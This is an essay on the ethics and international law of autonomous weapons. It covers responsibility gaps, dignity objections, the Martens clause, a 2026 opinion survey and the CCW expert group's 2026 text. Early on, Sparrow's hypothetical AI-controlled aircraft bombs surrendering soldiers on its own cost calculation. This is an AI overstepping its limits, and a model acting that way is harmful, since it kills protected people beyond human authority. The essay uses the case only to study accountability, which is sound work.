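One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No part is broken. The failure occurs because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but Matthias does not think this settles who is responsible for a particular failure. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he thinks society will have to deal with the responsibility gap in its morals and laws.

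In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. A similar point applies more strongly to an army with a learning weapon it cannot predict. The army can freeze the weapon's software, keep it away from civilians or leave it in storage, and can be held responsible if it does none of these. The philosopher Seumas Miller likewise argues that a self-learning weapon can sometimes be acceptable despite being unpredictable, provided the army uses it under restricted conditions.

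### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not made a mistake. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

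1. A means of fighting is unjust if it typically leaves nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the people it kills.
2. We cannot justly hold careful programmers responsible. They may have warned of the weapon's limits, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
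4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
5. There is no better candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The word "typically" allows for individual accidents. Sparrow thinks the least we owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for killing him. He also thinks war crimes trials would be pointless if nobody could identify the culprits.

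Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but they understand too little to be blamed for what they do. An army could still hold the commander responsible for what a machine does, but it would then sometimes punish officers for things they could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer.

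His argument covers fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. He uses "autonomous" to mean a machine with something like beliefs, desires and values, which it can revise through experience. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A drone that matches camera images to a fixed target profile is much more like those weapons than like his imaginary aircraft.

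### The programmers and the machine

Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers deserve blame, but negligence may cover more than he suggests. It could include releasing a weapon after too few tests, or issuing a warning too vague for a commander to use, such as "may misidentify vehicles in unfamiliar conditions." A defender of Sparrow can reply that some programmers will test thoroughly and warn clearly. Responsibility then passes to whoever uses the weapon, so Sparrow's argument depends mainly on whether the commander can be held responsible.

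The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. Sparrow had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a machine's suffering would count as punishment only if it moved us as a person's does. We would then have to care about the machine's death as we care about a soldier's, and armies would lose much of their reason for sending it instead of a soldier. The objection hardly matters for current weapons, since nobody believes they can suffer.

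According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the CCW's member states have also rejected the idea that accountability can pass to machines, and have therefore affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons. This position commits them to finding a responsible person but does not specify who that is.

### The commander

Commanders are already held responsible for artillery shells that land off target, even though they cannot predict where each shell will fall. Sparrow replies that the main problem is the commander's lack of control over the weapon's choices, not its unpredictability. A child sent to assassinate someone might be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the commander does not control what the child chooses to do.

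In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out, because it is negligent to entrust a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone. The argument works well against Kony, who also wanted unjust killings. It is weaker against a commander who has good evidence that a machine is more careful than soldiers, because relying on the machine would not be negligent.

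*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander's control lies in the decision to activate the weapon. The commander could have left it switched off, and could foresee that a weapon acting on its own might make errors. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar case by distinguishing outcomes from risks. A commander who releases a weapon over a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, but does control whether anyone there faces the risk of being bombed. He compares the commander to someone who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. That person cannot choose which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

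Unlike the killer, the commander may not want anyone to die. Himmelreich also compares the commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers on a dangerous mission in which one of them dies. The head of the team has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong. So control over a risk makes someone answerable, but not necessarily blameworthy. A defender of Sparrow could accept this and still maintain that nobody is to blame for the massacre itself.

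Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions with a kind of "blank check". That person's consent answers part of Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to officers. But a general who promises to go to prison for a robot's crimes has still not committed a crime. The proposal is more convincing for other duties, such as explaining what happened, resigning or making sure the victims' families receive compensation.

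### Whether every wrongful death needs a culprit

Simpson and Müller also reject the premise that just war requires a culprit whenever a weapon kills civilians. They compare weapons to bridges. If a 7-ton lorry brings down a bridge built for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If the bridge collapses because its concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because society reasonably decided to spend money on something other than a stronger bridge.

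Under one proposal, public authorities would set a weapon's "tolerance level", the reliability it must have. Engineers would build the weapon to that level, and commanders would use it only in the conditions the level covers. Each would be to blame for failing in their own task. If everyone did their part, some civilians might still die, perhaps one for every hundred combatants attacked, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

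Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting such deaths. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They consider the objection that these civilians never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. They reply with the example of a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown than before.

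The comparison with the dam assumes that the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a separate objection that such weapons may make war too likely. There is also little evidence comparing machines with soldiers, so it is hard to show that a weapon meets the first condition. The second condition may require human control. If someone watching a video feed would catch half of a weapon's wrong matches, an army that leaves this person out has not reduced the risk as far as it could.

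Sparrow's strongest reply is that a flood, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not select its victims. He thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Telling them that the failure rate was acceptable gives a reason but does not identify anyone responsible. Simpson and Müller answer that people will get used to robots, as they got used to artillery. Familiarity may reduce the horror of being killed by a robot, but the relatives still would not know whom to ask for an explanation.

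### A school bus and four forms of responsibility

Lawyers separate several questions that philosophers sometimes treat together. Moral blame depends on whether someone acted wrongly without an excuse. Criminal guilt requires an offence and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind. Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. State responsibility is a state's duty to remedy its breaches of international law.

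Suppose a unit releases a loitering munition over a road for half an hour to find enemy troop carriers. Tests have shown that it mistakes one civilian bus in ten for a troop carrier, so the manual restricts it to roads without civilian traffic. The munition works as designed but hits a school bus and kills nine children.

In one version, the commander had verified reliable reports that all civilians had left the area. In the other, the commander knew that five civilian buses would pass during that half hour and launched anyway. The buses made the chance of at least one wrong match about 41%.

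| Form of responsibility | Careful commander | Commander who knew about the buses |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Nobody, though the commander should explain the decision | The commander, and anyone who knowingly approved the launch |
| Criminal guilt | Nobody | Possibly the commander, if the court accepts recklessness |
| Command responsibility | Nobody | The commander's superiors, if the commander committed a crime and they culpably failed to act |
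| State responsibility | Probably no breach, so compensation is voluntary | The state, which owes reparation |

A commander who deliberately uses the munition to kill schoolchildren is as guilty under criminal law as one who uses a rifle. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the technology ethics institute IEET, points out that courts have long had doctrines for people who commit crimes by directing others. Recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is harder to prosecute. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a 41% chance falls well short of knowing that children will die. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians.

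*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two gaps in legal responsibility. The weapon carries out the attack but cannot form criminal intent, and the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the weapon would do. Careful records of what the commander knew at launch would make that denial harder.

Command responsibility is a poor fit for autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a weapon, though it resembles a subordinate, cannot commit one. The doctrine also depends on what the superior knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who "should have known". The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgement in the Blaškić case set a stricter test, under which the superior must have had information that put them on notice. As *Democratic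 Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out, a weapon acting at machine speed may produce no such information before it does harm.

A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of international law even when no guilty individual is identified. But if the commander took all feasible precautions, there may be no breach, and victims' families may have no legal claim. States sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did for the families of those killed on Iran Air 655. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states rather than individuals liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons. Payment does not guarantee an explanation, since a government can find out what happened and publish nothing.

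A remote pilot who reasonably mistook the bus for a troop carrier would not be guilty of a crime either. Some deaths in war already have no culprit under the law, so autonomy did not create this problem. But a pilot can describe what was on the screen and why it looked like a target, whereas the munition may leave no record.

In the careful commander's case, someone higher up may have accepted that such strikes would happen. Suppose an army launches 1,000 of these munitions and one launch in 500 kills civilians because a report was wrong. No individual commander expects to hit a school bus, but whoever approved the programme should expect about two such strikes. Matthias is right that a statistic does not explain a particular failure, but it can still show which official has to justify the risk to the families.

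### When blame falls on the nearest operator

People often blame whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish based the idea on case studies of civilian accidents, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

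One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Workers had mistakenly left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. With no direct reading of the coolant level, the operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make serious errors, but managers had ignored earlier filter problems, and designers had given the crew misleading instruments.

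Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a mostly reliable machine, which people do badly.

This pattern is not inevitable. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, for example, looked well beyond the crew. But a badly written control rule could encourage the pattern. Suppose the rule requires an officer to approve every strike, and the army gives that officer ten seconds to decide and no information about the target except the software's label. The officer will probably miss most of the software's mistakes, and will be on record as having approved every wrongful strike that results. The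 manufacturer and the general who set the pace can both point to that approval. Sparrow raised part of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether we could still blame a pilot who relied on false information from an AI system.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) fears that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their responsibility. An army where this happens can also scapegoat its operators. For example, a senior officer may say that the software chose the target, while investigators charge the lieutenant who approved it.

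### Control that would close the gap

The argument from responsibility supports human control, but not every form of it. For weapons with fixed software, the responsibility gap usually arises because armies divide knowledge and power among different people. Engineers know the error rate, intelligence staff know about the bus route, and a commander under pressure launches without knowing either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists an "active responsibility gap" alongside gaps in blame and explanation. It arises when no human is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm.

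A rule could close much of that gap by naming the person who decides to activate the weapon and giving that person the test results, current information about civilians, and the authority to narrow the search or refuse the launch. This would also help satisfy the tracing condition, under which at least one person must understand the weapon and their responsibility for it. Developers would have to disclose known weaknesses, and the officials who accept a failure rate would have to sign that decision. Having someone approve each strike would help further only if that person has time and an independent view of the target.

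Liu and Xu expect a clear framework for accountability if people can prove that they met their duties of control at the critical stages. Such proof would protect a conscientious operator from unfair blame. It could also clear everyone in the case of the careful commander, leaving the children's families with nobody to hold responsible. Better human control cannot prevent every such case, because careful people still make mistakes and receive false reports. If the state had a duty to investigate, explain what happened and pay compensation without proof of fault, the families would at least get an answer.

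Sparrow's and Matthias's arguments are strongest against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because even a well-informed commander with full authority cannot know what risk they are accepting. None of the arguments above shows that a person must approve every strike, or that Sparrow's conclusion holds for a radar-seeking munition over open sea.

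## Whether being killed by a machine's decision violates dignity

Suppose an autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and a named officer answers for every launch. It finds and lawfully kills an armed enemy infantryman who is not surrendering. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that the army has still wronged him, because no human decided that he should die. If they are right, better software will never remove the need for human control.

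In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the legal scholar Heyns (2017) asks separately whether machines can target properly and whether they should have power over life and death. For the first question, he imagines a kind of Turing test in which experts compare the results of attacks and try to tell which were carried out by a machine and which by soldiers. Passing that test would not settle whether machines should have this power.

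### Authority, dignity, respect and reasons

The philosopher Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases his objection on who has the authority to kill:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone with authority to use force has considered whether it is justified in the case at hand.
2. A commander may pass that authority only to another responsible human being, whose conduct the commander must then oversee.
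3. A machine is not a responsible agent.
4. So nobody may leave the decision to a machine, however accurate it is.

Asaro supports the first premise by comparing war with a court. People on trial can question a rule, dispute whether it fits their case and appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced the judge would take away these opportunities even if its verdicts were better. He thinks the law of war likewise requires combatants to consider the lives they may take, as well as to distinguish soldiers from civilians correctly. If software can make that distinction better than people do, he wants it to advise the person who decides.

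Asaro's comparison with a trial has limits, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from a human attacker either. The law lets armies attack combatants because of their status, without identifying them individually. An officer who shells a trench hardly thinks about each man in it. Asaro's argument therefore supports a duty to judge each attack, which is a much weaker duty than the one a judge owes a defendant.

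Heyns had raised his objection earlier as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing. In 2013 he submitted a report to the Human Rights Council that called for national moratoria on these weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) recounts. His 2017 article rests mainly on dignity:

1. Everyone has a right to be treated as an irreplaceable individual, including a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill.
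2. Attackers respect this right only if someone who understands the value of a life judges that force is necessary in the particular case.
3. A machine cannot understand this, and the people who program or activate it decide in advance, without knowing the case.
4. So leaving the decision to a machine violates the dignity of the person it kills.

Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody then weighs the individual case. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile applies this kind of rule.

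He also argues that a human attacker may show mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged American B-17 bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down, which would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have fired. The discretion that allows such mercy also lets soldiers be crueller than the law permits. An army could program its machines to spare crippled bombers, but programmers can provide for mercy only in situations they have thought of.

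Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which holds that even enemies must direct violence at each other as people. Sparrow argues that an army treats people like vermin when it sends machines to find and kill them with no human attending to them, and so fails to respect them even if every strike is lawful. On this view, the wrong lies partly in what the act expresses. Sparrow accepts that this depends partly on convention, as does what counts as insulting a corpse.

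Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser located the fault in the killer rather than in the killer's relationship to the person killed. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they argued that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as protecting others from an unjust attack. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or something like them. A machine has none, so it cannot kill for the right reasons.

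One thought experiment involves a sociopath who enlists because he enjoys killing but never breaks a rule. Other things being equal, most people would want the army to send someone else. An autonomous weapon takes no pleasure in killing, but like the sociopath, it doesn't act for the reasons a decent soldier would. If it spared many more civilians, though, that could outweigh its lack of those reasons.

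### Testing the arguments on cases

In a hypothetical case, a sentry sees a man with a rifle and shoots him without thinking. The man turns out to be an enemy soldier on his way to attack. At the next post, a machine uses its sensors to correctly identify another attacker and fires. If dignity requires that someone actually deliberate before the killing, the sentry has violated it as much as the machine has. If it requires only that someone could have deliberated, an army can meet the requirement with a sentry who is able to deliberate but shoots without doing so.

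Asaro accepts that a decision like the sentry's is not good enough, and writes that an operator who has to approve targets without time or information may be "no better than an automaton". By his standard, the hurried approvals that officers reportedly gave in Gaza are not good enough either. A defender can add that the sentry has neglected a duty and his superiors can retrain or punish him for it, whereas an army that replaces him with a machine has abolished the duty. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for deciding, but it does not show that the machine's victim suffered a worse wrong than the sentry's victim did.

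Killing at a distance is a harder problem for these arguments. An officer enters the coordinates of a barracks into a cruise missile, and an hour later it kills forty soldiers whom nobody on the attacking side has seen. Another officer releases an autonomous drone, programmed to find soldiers, over the same barracks. In both cases the victims cannot appeal to anyone's mercy, but only the first officer chose exactly what to strike and when.

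The difference shrinks as the drone's search gets narrower. If the drone searches only the barracks yard for five minutes, its user has decided nearly as much as the missile's user. Heyns more or less accepts this, saying that operators who send a weapon where there are no civilians have made the decisions about distinction and proportionality themselves, and that the time between activation and attack matters. His argument therefore applies to vague decisions made long in advance, which a cruise missile strike can also involve and a tightly limited drone strike may avoid.

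Suppose a conscript who plans to surrender can choose who will attack his position. A careless human squad shoots 20 of every 100 people who try to surrender, while a carefully designed machine shoots five. These figures are invented, and no developer has shown that a machine can recognise surrender so well. But with those odds, the conscript and his family would surely choose the machine.

The machine could still wrong the conscript even though he chose it. A prisoner may prefer a humiliating search to a beating, although both violate his rights. Asaro would also reject the two options and offer a third, a careful soldier advised by the machine. That is the best answer when there is a radio link and enough time. Under heavy jamming, the conscript may have only the first two options.

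Heyns denies that saving lives through better targeting outweighs dignity, because he thinks the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival. This is the least convincing part of his case. The squad kills 15 more people in every hundred than the machine does, and a soldier who shoots a man with his hands up also treats him as an object, so killings like that count as offences against dignity too.

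### Whether dignity is too vague, and whether bombing offends it as much

In a 2016 essay, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued that writers on autonomous weapons had stretched the idea of dignity too far. He wanted to reserve the term for grave wrongs to individuals, such as torture and degradation. He thought it makes little difference to the victims whether a bomb comes from a crewed aircraft or a machine.

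Heyns can reply that dignity is useful in law despite being vague. It is an explicit right in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, though not in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people of such outrages. But the tribunal's best-known cases concerned detainees, whose captors could easily have treated them better, so those cases offer little guidance on how to respect someone while lawfully trying to kill him.

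Heyns argues that knowing a machine may one day kill them affects people's dignity while they are alive, and that the way a life ends is part of its meaning. This is his reply to the objection that the dead do not care what killed them. He also notes that the law of war protects the dignity of the dead. That rule shows that someone can be wronged without feeling it, but not that an attack by a machine is such a wrong.

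The comparison with bombing is a stronger objection to the dignity argument. A family under a high-altitude bomber has almost no chance of appealing to the crew, and Heyns concedes that many targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal for mercy. He replies that the hope of mercy has never been completely excluded, whereas a machine excludes it. But people in the path of a cruise missile or an artillery shell already have no such hope. A consistent defender of dignity could condemn those weapons too, but no army would give up artillery for that reason.

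Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several senses. She points out that other weapons do too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Her advice seems right, because the victim of a wrongful strike loses a life he should have kept, and that surely matters more to him than how the attacker made the decision.

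*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets and argues that they also dehumanise the people who use them, because official authorisation and routine make killing easier and wear down moral restraint. If this is true, investigators should be able to find evidence of it in how armies behave. The paper also objects that many people who expect machines to kill more humanely are relying on an idealised picture of the machines.

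### The Martens clause

Some opponents argue that these moral objections already have legal force. They rely on the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern version, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a lawyer can argue that the clause applies to them.

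Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a cautious reading, it means that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty mentions it. On a bolder reading, a weapon can be illegal solely because it violates the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that the clause alone made every use of those weapons illegal. That is a discouraging precedent for the bolder reading.

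Opinion surveys are relevant to this debate because the Martens Clause refers to "public conscience". If most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, opponents can cite this as evidence that the weapons violate the clause. But the clause does not specify whose opinion counts, how large a majority is needed, or whether a quick answer to a pollster reflects conscience.

In his 2016 article *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz tested how firm such answers were. Earlier surveys had found that most Americans who gave an opinion opposed autonomous weapons, but had asked about them without any context. Horowitz varied the circumstances his American respondents read about. Opposition shrank when the weapons would protect US troops, and when other countries or armed groups were developing them. His experiments predate the drone war in Ukraine, so they are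 a poor guide to current levels of support, but they do show that the opposition people express when asked about "killer robots" without context is less settled than a moral conviction.

### The nine-country survey of 2026

Jungherr and colleagues provide much broader evidence from an online survey in nine countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

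| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | AI identifying targets for air strikes is appropriate | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |
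| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. People in Spain agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions on their own, yet on average they also rated a machine that does so as fairly appropriate.

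The question's wording may explain some of this. It described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which could mean vehicles, and did not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect a question about an offensive weapon to draw more principled opposition. The averages may also overstate support somewhat, because people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses. About 12% of respondents rated none, mostly because they felt unable to judge.

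Respondents whose moral objections were one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous system only modestly lower, by about 0.17 points. Those who were one standard deviation more positive about AI's benefits for society rated the system 0.74 points higher. The survey cannot show that either attitude caused the ratings. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have more direct experience of these wars.

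Campaigners can cite the last column of the table, and defence ministries can cite the first. The survey supports Roff and Moyes's premise that most people want human control over force, but it shows no public revulsion at a particular autonomous weapon. The survey is therefore weak evidence for the claim that the Martens clause already forbids all autonomous weapons.

### A ban or a duty to decide

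Asaro's and Heyns's arguments support a duty to have humans decide on the use of force. Asaro wants an informed and considered decision in "each and every use of force". Heyns asks for deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not before every shot, and he doubts that a blanket ban on autonomy would work well. Either duty would also forbid people to approve a decision-support system's proposed targets without thought, which a ban on autonomy would not. The argument from right reasons supports at most a weaker duty, which a large enough gain in accuracy could override. A commander who launches a weapon for good reasons may even satisfy this weaker duty, if the weapon is only a tool.

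For weapons aimed at people, a strict duty and a ban often have the same effect. If a guard must consider each intruder before the gun at the ammunition depot fires, the gun is no longer autonomous. The two rules differ when a decision before launch is enough to satisfy the duty. Suppose an officer has good evidence that a trench holds only enemy soldiers, and sends drones to hunt them there for ten minutes. Heyns could probably accept this, since the officer has considered a particular attack, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid it.

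Of these arguments, only Sparrow's clearly supports the ban in that case. If hunting people with machines expresses contempt for them, the officer's careful thought beforehand does not change that. Sparrow's argument also gives some reason to treat weapons that target tanks differently. Unlike the drones over the trench, those weapons search for machines rather than people, though they can kill a tank's crew just as surely.

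The argument is vulnerable because it depends on the convention that killing by machine expresses contempt. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to killing by robots, after which it might no longer express contempt. A treaty could help preserve the convention, but governments would first have to share the sense that such killing is contemptuous, and the 2026 survey did not ask about weapons that hunt individual people. The risk to soldiers who are surrendering or wounded is a stronger reason for a ban, because it does not depend on what people think a machine's attack expresses.

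## The human control rules that states and suppliers have set

Between 2024 and 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, meaning provisions that could later go into a treaty or into a document without legal force. It adopted them by consensus late on 4 September 2026, in a report that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Any of the 128 states parties could have blocked the text, and the group dropped several widely supported provisions during the negotiations.

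### From the December draft to the September report

The last year of talks built on *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the adopted version.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | Same core, but leaves out attacks where people decide the specific target and the time |
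| Purpose of human judgement and control | Compliance with international law, especially the law of war | Compliance with the law of armed conflict |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Yes | Yes |
| Deactivation | In time, or by a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction | As far as possible |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | No |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | No |
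| Ban on targeting people | No | No |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if nobody can use the weapon lawfully | Deleted |
| Due regard for ethics | Yes | Deleted |

The definition remained largely intact. Under the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets or an army used it only to destroy objects. Some delegations wanted to cover only systems whose makers intended them to attack on their own, or whose main function was to do so, but they did not succeed. Before the adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that a system's capabilities are what matter, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. So a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by selling a drone as a pilot's aid if its software can also find and attack targets on its own.

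The exception for specific targets also covers a specific group of targets. In den Bosch explained that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. "The four lorries parked at this crossroads" would be such a group, but "military lorries in this valley" would be a category from which the weapon chooses, so the weapon would still count as autonomous. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia is a borderline case. On the chair's reading, "propane tanks" is a category, so the definition applies. A government defending the attack could answer that the tanks at one named petrol station are a group its officers had determined.

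The December draft called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for lawful use and listed measures states should take to ensure it. A human would assess the legal obligations. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the attack.

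The September report kept the chain of human command and the limits on targets, time and area. It provides for deactivation only as far as possible, which may mean only a timer under heavy jamming. It lists the limits without giving values for them, so a government could release a swarm over a town for six hours and call that duration appropriate. Its critics would have to use the general law of war to show that it was not.

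Even the order of the words may matter. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" no longer has to describe the control. This would suit the United States, which objected in March to the term "human control". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless interprets the report as affirming that compliance with the law requires both human control and human judgement. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which also lost its references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

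The ICRC got neither of the limits it had proposed in August, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. It also lost a ban it had called essential, on using weapons whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC, in a paper for the November conference, said the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit and restrict and had only confirmed general principles.

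The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would have given critics a precise sentence to cite against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, which is probably why both sides cared about it. States that opposed the ban could argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but if the ban were redundant, it would not burden an army that already follows the law.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer himself. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of buyers diverting such weapons to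 others. Without the paragraph, the elements mainly cover the armies that use the weapons and hardly mention the countries that sell them. Exporters still have duties under any other agreements they have joined, such as the Arms Trade Treaty.

Turkey, which exports armed drones, also put its interpretation on record. It reads every "must" in the text as an existing obligation that applies to a state only as far as that state is already bound. It said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

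France was ready to accept the text but also stressed that it was not a treaty, so this interpretation is less radical than it sounds. The elements have no legal force of their own, but they give governments a common definition and a list of measures to negotiate over. Turkey's statement matters more for later negotiations, because in it Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards binding rules.

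### Two more years without a decision on legal force

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, endorsed the elements and told the expert group to turn them into a complete document by 2028. The group must also recommend the document's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
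|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Document of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision says "develop" instead of "negotiate" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The change matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled the legal form in advance. Under the adopted mandate, the experts must agree on their report by consensus, so a single government can still block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028.

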